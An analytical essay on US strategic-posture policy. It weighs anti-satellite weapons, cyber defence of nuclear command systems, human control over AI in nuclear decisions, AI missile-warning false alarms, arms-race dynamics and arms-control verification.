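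Supporters say that such weapons deter attacks on American satellites because China and Russia would expect to lose their own. This argument has become more plausible now that China operates more than a thousand satellites. But the United States fights far from home and depends heavily on space, so losing satellites on both sides could still leave it worse off. For this reason, the U.S. Space Force sees a situation in which neither side can fully use space as undesirable.

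Protecting forces on the ground and at sea is the better argument. China relies heavily on satellites to aim its missiles at moving carriers, so jamming a reconnaissance satellite as it passes over the fleet could save thousands of lives. The jamming need not affect China's nuclear warning, and its effect ends when the operator switches off the jammer.

The danger comes from weapons that can reach early-warning satellites or the links used for nuclear orders. Chinese leaders who knew that the United States had such weapons would have reason to fear being blinded, even if American commanders intended to leave those satellites alone. According to the doctrine, effective attacks made before a threat materialises may also reduce the need for defence. This is sensible advice for winning a battle in space, but it favours whoever moves first. The doctrine also normally gives the units carrying out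 a task considerable latitude in planning it, which could be risky if a unit did not know that its target also served nuclear forces.

The United States could keep its jammers and other temporary means of disrupting reconnaissance while forgoing weapons against high-orbit warning satellites. It would give up some military advantage, particularly if China used its warning satellites to track American conventional missiles. That loss seems worth accepting so that Chinese leaders can still see that no nuclear attack is coming.

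The emphasis has shifted from resilience towards offence, at least in official language. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the new doctrine does not use the word "resilience" and lists the same measures under "passive space defense". Defense One (2025) found officials increasingly vocal about the need for weapons in space. The satellite launches later that year show that the Space Force was still funding resilience.

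### Threatening a response

The commissioners want the United States to say explicitly that it will respond to attacks on essential satellites. An enemy might otherwise assume that such an attack carries little risk because nobody dies. In the 2017 National Security Strategy, the United States had already promised a deliberate response to attacks on critical parts of its space system, at a time and place of its choosing.

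A threat to retaliate is credible only if the response fits the attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might consider nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command or warning systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries might dismiss it as "bluster". A president would find it hard to justify killing large numbers of people over a satellite. A threat of conventional strikes on the launcher or jammer responsible would be more credible, though carrying it out might mean bombing the Chinese or Russian mainland. Russia makes a comparable nuclear threat in its published doctrine, which allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt Russian nuclear retaliation.

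The threshold for responding to interference with satellites is difficult to set. Russian jamming has disrupted satellite navigation around the Baltic for years without provoking a military response, so a threat that covered every kind of interference would soon lose credibility. A list of protected satellites would be clearer, but it would tell an enemy which ones mattered most and suggest that the rest could be attacked without retaliation. A workable rule might cover any lasting loss of missile warning or nuclear communications, whatever the method. Officials would still argue over whether a satellite had been attacked or had broken down, and they would have less information than usual. Using some satellites only for nuclear command would make the rule easier to apply, since an attacker could hardly claim to have been aiming at something else.

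### Cyber defence

The commissioners recommend that cyber defences for delivery platforms, warheads and NC3 adapt as threats change. Nuclear weapons stay in service for decades, far longer than any piece of software remains safe. Until 2019, the system that sent orders to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks, which were hard to maintain but also hard to hack remotely. Modern replacements work better but give intruders more ways in.

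The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, described this work to Congress in April and warned that rivals' advances in space, cyber and conventional strike could cause sudden strategic shifts.

Auditors have found basic cybersecurity work unfinished at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes and maintains American warheads. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency had fully carried out four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*, the agency also had no strategy for managing cyber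 risk in the weapons. A follow-up in 2023, which HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* summarises, found that it was still listing the weapons and manufacturing equipment that might be vulnerable. Adaptive defence was therefore still some way off when the commissioners recommended it, because the agency could not protect equipment it had not yet identified.

These findings do not show that anyone has broken into a warhead, and they provide little information about NC3, which the Pentagon runs. The DoD Office of Inspector General took up NC3 cybersecurity in January 2026, and its *Project Announcement* (2026) describes an audit of how effectively the department is reducing cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems.

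Better cyber defence is the easiest of the commission's remedies to support. It makes American retaliation more dependable without endangering anyone else's, and it reduces the chance that leaders will face a false or missing warning. But officials who discover a hacker in a command network during a crisis would still have to guess the hacker's intent, because someone who is copying files one day may be able to disable the network the next.

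### Norms for peacetime

The commissioners also favour norms for peacetime behaviour in space and cyberspace, some of which already exist. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In December of that year, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same, while Russia and China voted against it. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The later intrusions on Guam suggest that governments interpret such promises loosely.

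Acton proposes two narrower rules. The first is an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important warning and communications satellites. Nobody has yet destroyed a satellite that high, so no government would have to give up a proven weapon. Other countries could easily detect a missile test, but they would struggle to tell whether a small satellite approaching another was inspecting it or practising an attack. The second rule, a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, would be even harder to define and enforce. Intelligence agencies want to read an adversary's messages, and the United States has reportedly used cyber attacks to disrupt North Korean missile tests.

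The politics have worsened since the commission reported. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, and that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Norms would probably also break down once a war began. But if countries left warning satellites alone in peacetime, any interference would stand out, and leaders would have more reason to investigate it early. Washington could start by offering Beijing a version of its 1971 agreement with Moscow. This would require each side to report interference with its warning systems but would not restrict any weapon.

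## Artificial intelligence and the case for fielding new technology while studying its risks

The commissioners write less about artificial intelligence (AI) than about satellites or missiles, and their treatment of it varies by chapter. In their account of the threats, they list AI among the emerging technologies that could pose strategic and even existential dangers. When they discuss nuclear forces, they expect AI to help American weapons survive an attack and stay effective. In the chapter on non-nuclear capabilities, they recommend using it to detect changes and patterns, so that rivals surprise American leaders less often.

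One technology can do all of this, so the chapters do not contradict each other. The commissioners still gave little guidance on which uses to accept. They asked for ethical limits and the "deliberate incorporation of human decision-making", but set no rule on AI in nuclear launch decisions.

The Biden administration had set such a rule a year earlier, in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A human is in the loop when the system cannot go ahead until a person acts. The word "informing" matters because software can shape a decision long before anyone gives an order.

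### An AI tool for missile warning

Software could study images from infrared warning satellites and flag possible missile launches. It might notice a faint or unusual launch that a tired analyst would miss. In the previous section's example, satellites detected 95 per cent of real attacks, and a radar alarm during a conventional war had a less than 5 per cent chance of signalling a nuclear attack if working satellites had seen no launch. If the software raised the detection rate to 99.5 per cent, that chance would fall to about half a per cent, and leaders could dismiss the radar alarm with more confidence.

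The software could also save time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 to assess the warning and brief the president, and the forces need 10 to receive an order and fire. That leaves the president 10 minutes to decide. If the software cut the assessment by 3 minutes, the president would have 13.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the satellites record 10,000 bursts of heat a year, including space launches, missile tests and fires, and the software mistakes one of them for an attack. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but if a real attack comes once a century, about 99 in every 100 of its attack warnings are false. Operators would learn to trust it because it classifies thousands of ordinary events correctly, but that record is very little evidence that an attack warning is real.

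Developers would also have few real examples for training the software. China has tested missiles in the Pacific only three times, most recently in July 2026, according to Perry World House, and nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to rely heavily on simulations, which may leave out the unusual conditions that cause false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, which he could not have learned from the satellite data.

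People do not always question a computer's warning as Petrov did. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft and shot them down. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

Combining sensors creates a further risk if one program interprets all the data, because a single mistake can set off several alarms. Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 95 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and leaders initially put the chance of attack at 1 per cent. If both sensors raise the alarm independently, that chance rises to about 99 per cent. If one program interprets both feeds and a single mistake would produce both alarms, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is only about 49 per cent. In the first section's example,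 leaders who expected 80 of their 100 warheads to survive would fire once they were 94 per cent sure of an attack. Those leaders would fire after these two alarms if they believed the alarms were independent, but would wait if they knew about the shared program.

Keeping a human in the loop offers limited protection against this kind of error. In discussions for a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group (NTI, 2025), scientific advisers raised the concern that human involvement may be "necessary but insufficient" when AI makes information unreliable. A president with full control of the decision may still get it wrong after seeing two high-confidence warnings on a screen.

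Faster warnings from AI may not give the president more time to decide. Daryl Kimball warned in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed could endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. If warnings arrived three minutes sooner, planners might move the deadline for a response up by the same amount. The tool seems worth having if a separate team still checks the raw satellite data and the extra time is used to verify the warning.

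### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this publicly with the United States before. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp, who had recommended this kind of agreement earlier in 2024, call the agreement a "valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

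The agreement is narrower than the American promise of 2022, since it covers only the decision itself. Both countries could install the missile-warning tool in its most dangerous form and still comply. It is also a statement by two leaders, with no treaty or means of verification. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. The disavowals are unsurprising, because few leaders want to give a machine that power and they give up little by promising not to. A promise about warning software would require them to give up more and would be harder to verify, since inspectors would need to see some of a country's most secret computer systems.

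American rules go somewhat further. In October 2024 the Biden administration barred national security agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Two months later Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. The act covers the order and its execution, and it restricts software that informs the president less than the 2022 review does.

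Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, accepts that humans must decide. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said so in an October 2024 speech, in which he also praised AI for giving commanders a "decision advantage". In remarks for the Arms Control Association, Kimball quotes Cotton on AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Kimball also quotes Cotton's successor, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data.

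Scharre and Depp give a calmer account, writing that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. Both accounts can be true if Strategic Command uses AI mainly to analyse data and has kept it away from launch procedures. But a missile-warning tool also analyses data, so a commander could describe it in the same reassuring words. Integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities, as Cotton hopes to do, could also add to the existing problem of entanglement by making them share software.

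### The argument for staying ahead

The commissioners argue that the United States must lead in AI and other emerging technologies because rivals are adopting them, and falling behind could expose it to strategic surprise and "unknowable but serious risks to strategic stability". They quote an earlier panel created by Congress, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders took a similar view. "We should embrace the AI competition", those leaders wrote in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*.

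Rivals of the United States are almost certainly adopting AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese military writers expect AI to transform warfare. How far AI has spread into Chinese or Russian nuclear units is much less clear. Perry World House argues that a military's advantage comes more often from working a new capability into its training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it, and that this takes a long time. The United States might therefore have years to respond to a Chinese laboratory breakthrough. But American forces would also need years to put a response into use, which is a reason to start early.

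The claim that falling behind brings "unknowable but serious" risks is weaker. If the risks of falling behind are unknowable, it is hard to be sure that they exceed the risks of fielding an immature system. The commissioners could reply that a government can test, restrict or withdraw its own system but not a rival's. This reply is good, but it supports research and intelligence more strongly than deployment. American scientists could build a prototype to learn whether AI can find hidden missile launchers, without giving the prototype to the units that would fire at them. Supporters of rapid fielding would say that soldiers find faults and uses that laboratory tests miss. This is often true, but nobody can test a nuclear warning tool in a real nuclear attack.

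A technological lead may not make a country much safer, even if falling behind is dangerous. Bracken (2026) writes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that in technological competition "no advantage lasts very long because others copy it". He concludes that countries need more research, both to stay ahead and to monitor competitors. The commissioners would probably agree, but a short-lived lead is a weak basis for stability lasting to 2035.

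The effect of an American lead on stability also depends on which technology it is in. Bracken explains how AI, combined with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, can track targets that survive by moving or hiding. He compares this to an insurance company's phone app that records where customers drive, learns their habits and can detect when a teenager has taken the car. Software could in principle learn the habits of a missile truck and its crew in the same way. Many Chinese and Russian missiles depend on such trucks to survive, so exposing them could be as destabilising as the new weapon in the first section's example. An American lead in protecting command networks from hackers would have no such effect. The commissioners recommend that the United States lead without distinguishing between these cases.

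### Whether rivals would race

Chinese officials can use the commissioners' reasoning to argue that China must lead in AI, because the United States is adopting it and falling behind would bring serious but unknowable risks. If both governments reason this way, each one's effort confirms the other's fears, and neither gets the safety it wanted. This has already happened to some extent with hypersonic weapons, where American officials have cited Chinese missiles as a reason to build their own.

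Lynn Rusten, who ran the nuclear policy programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), made a related criticism soon after the report came out. She accepted the commission's assessment of the threat but, according to NTI, called the report a "worst case defense planning document" and thought it undervalued diplomacy and arms control. NTI also objects that the commissioners did not consider how Russia and China might respond to their recommendations. This is a serious omission because stability depends on what both sides do.

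Robert Scher, one of the commissioners, answered the charge of fuelling an arms race at the event where Rusten spoke. He argued that China and Russia are modernising and expanding their arsenals whatever the United States does, according to the Atlantic Council's *There’s a new, more dangerous, and more competitive environment afoot*. Scher was talking about nuclear weapons, but his argument also applies fairly well to AI in general, because China has commercial reasons to develop it that are unrelated to American forces. The argument is less convincing for particular military uses, because China's effort to track American submarines might depend partly on what the United States does to track Chinese missile trucks.

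A simple model shows how much depends on this. Two countries each choose whether to field a tool for finding the other's hidden missiles. Each values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We field** | 2.5 | 1 |

Fielding alone is worth slightly less than mutual restraint because the lead is brief and makes the rival quicker to fire. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

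3*q* > 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above two-thirds. Scher in effect puts *q* well below that. Rusten wants diplomacy to raise it. A reader who thinks a lead would last longer can replace the 2.5 with a 4, and then fielding is better whatever the rival does. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore turns on how long leads last and whether governments can check on each other.

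In *The Strategic Posture Commission’s Amazing Trip Back to the Future*, Al Mauroni (2023), then director of the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, compares the commission's work to NSC-68, a 1950 government memorandum that urged a huge American build-up against the Soviet Union. He thinks the commissioners, like the memorandum's drafters, ignored alternatives to military competition and left out the cost. He lists AI among the things the commissioners wanted to fund, but most of his article is about nuclear forces and missile defence.

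NSC-68 favoured developing the hydrogen bomb, and the bomb's history gives some support to each side. The United States tested its first in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon nine months later and one of comparable design in 1955, so the American lead lasted about three years. But Soviet scientists had begun work before President Truman decided in 1950 to pursue the bomb, and American restraint might only have let the Soviet Union build one first.

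Before Mauroni's article appeared, Creedon and Gottemoeller had said that the commission emphasized conventional capability and was not asking for a large nuclear buildup. That is a reasonable answer to people who saw the report as a call for more warheads. But it does not address an AI race, because a tool that finds missile trucks threatens a nuclear force even when the weapons it guides are conventional.

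Trying to lead in AI also has no clear end point, so cost matters. Mauroni recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren told the commission's leaders she was uncomfortable with a "blank check". Kyl called the effort "an affordable thing" if it prevented nuclear war, while Creedon said the Defense Department would have to do the analysis. Neither answer helps an official decide how large a lead in AI is enough.

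### Fast purchasing and slow assessment

The commissioners recommend spending more on research and finding faster ways to buy its results. In the Strategic Posture Commission's testimony to Congress, Creedon and Kyl said that government research was once at the cutting edge but private companies now lead in many areas, and that the Pentagon and the Energy Department will have to change how they buy in order to work with them. This is sound advice for software, which can become outdated in less time than it takes to write the requirements for a traditional weapons programme.

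The commissioners also ask for two assessments. The Defense Department would study the threats from AI, quantum computing and novel biological weapons, and the Defense, Energy and State departments would together review capabilities that could be destabilising. Including the State Department makes sense, since its diplomats are more likely than weapons buyers to ask how Beijing will react. But the commissioners do not require either assessment to be finished before new technology is fielded, or say what officials should do if the reviewers find that a system already in service is dangerous.

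Neither assessment appears to have become public. The Congressional Research Service's account of the report's reception and follow-up, updated in December 2025, mentions neither. The departments may have done the work in secret, and the annual briefings that Congress required on the commission's recommendations could cover it. Congress has since asked for work that overlaps with the Pentagon study. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, which is to examine risks and rivals' progress and report in early 2027, more than three years after the commission published its report.

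Purchasing has moved faster. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to favour commercial products and quicker forms of contract. In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He judged that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of AI that does not behave quite as intended, which is probably true for software that schedules aircraft repairs.

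Holding up every use of AI until three departments agree on a report would be a mistake. Most uses have no bearing on nuclear stability, and by the time the reviewers finished, the models they had studied would be obsolete. The case for waiting is much stronger for tools that feed nuclear warning systems, find an enemy's nuclear forces or connect conventional and nuclear command, because commanders will find such tools hard to give up once they have built their plans around them. The commissioners could have asked Congress to withhold money for those few uses until the joint review was done, much as legislators later proposed withholding money until the Pentagon gave its first briefing. Commercial software may be easier to assess than older military systems because, as Perry World House points out, its standards and testing practices are already partly public.

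### Technology for verifying arms control

The commissioners support one kind of research that could slow an arms race. They think political conditions rule out new arms control treaties for now, but they want the United States to develop ways to verify limits on all types of nuclear weapon. Commissioners at the Atlantic Council event added that the country should work out what an agreement with both Russia and China would need.

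Verifying a limit on all warheads would be technically difficult. New START limited deployed long-range forces, and inspectors could count missiles and the objects mounted on them. A treaty on all warheads would have to include those in storage, which are small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Inspectors would also have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it was made. One approach uses a device that measures the object's radiation, compares it with that of a known warhead, and displays only "yes" or "no". Each side then has to trust that the other has not tampered with the device.

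AI could help monitor missile forces from above. In 2021 independent American researchers found fields of new Chinese missile silos by searching commercial satellite pictures, and software could search far larger areas for similar construction. But software that can count missile trucks for a treaty can also find them for an attack. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to exchange pictures only after a delay of several days. A picture that old is still good evidence of how many trucks a country has, but it is of little use for hitting one that has since driven away. Each government would still be unsure what the other could see with its own satellites in the meantime.
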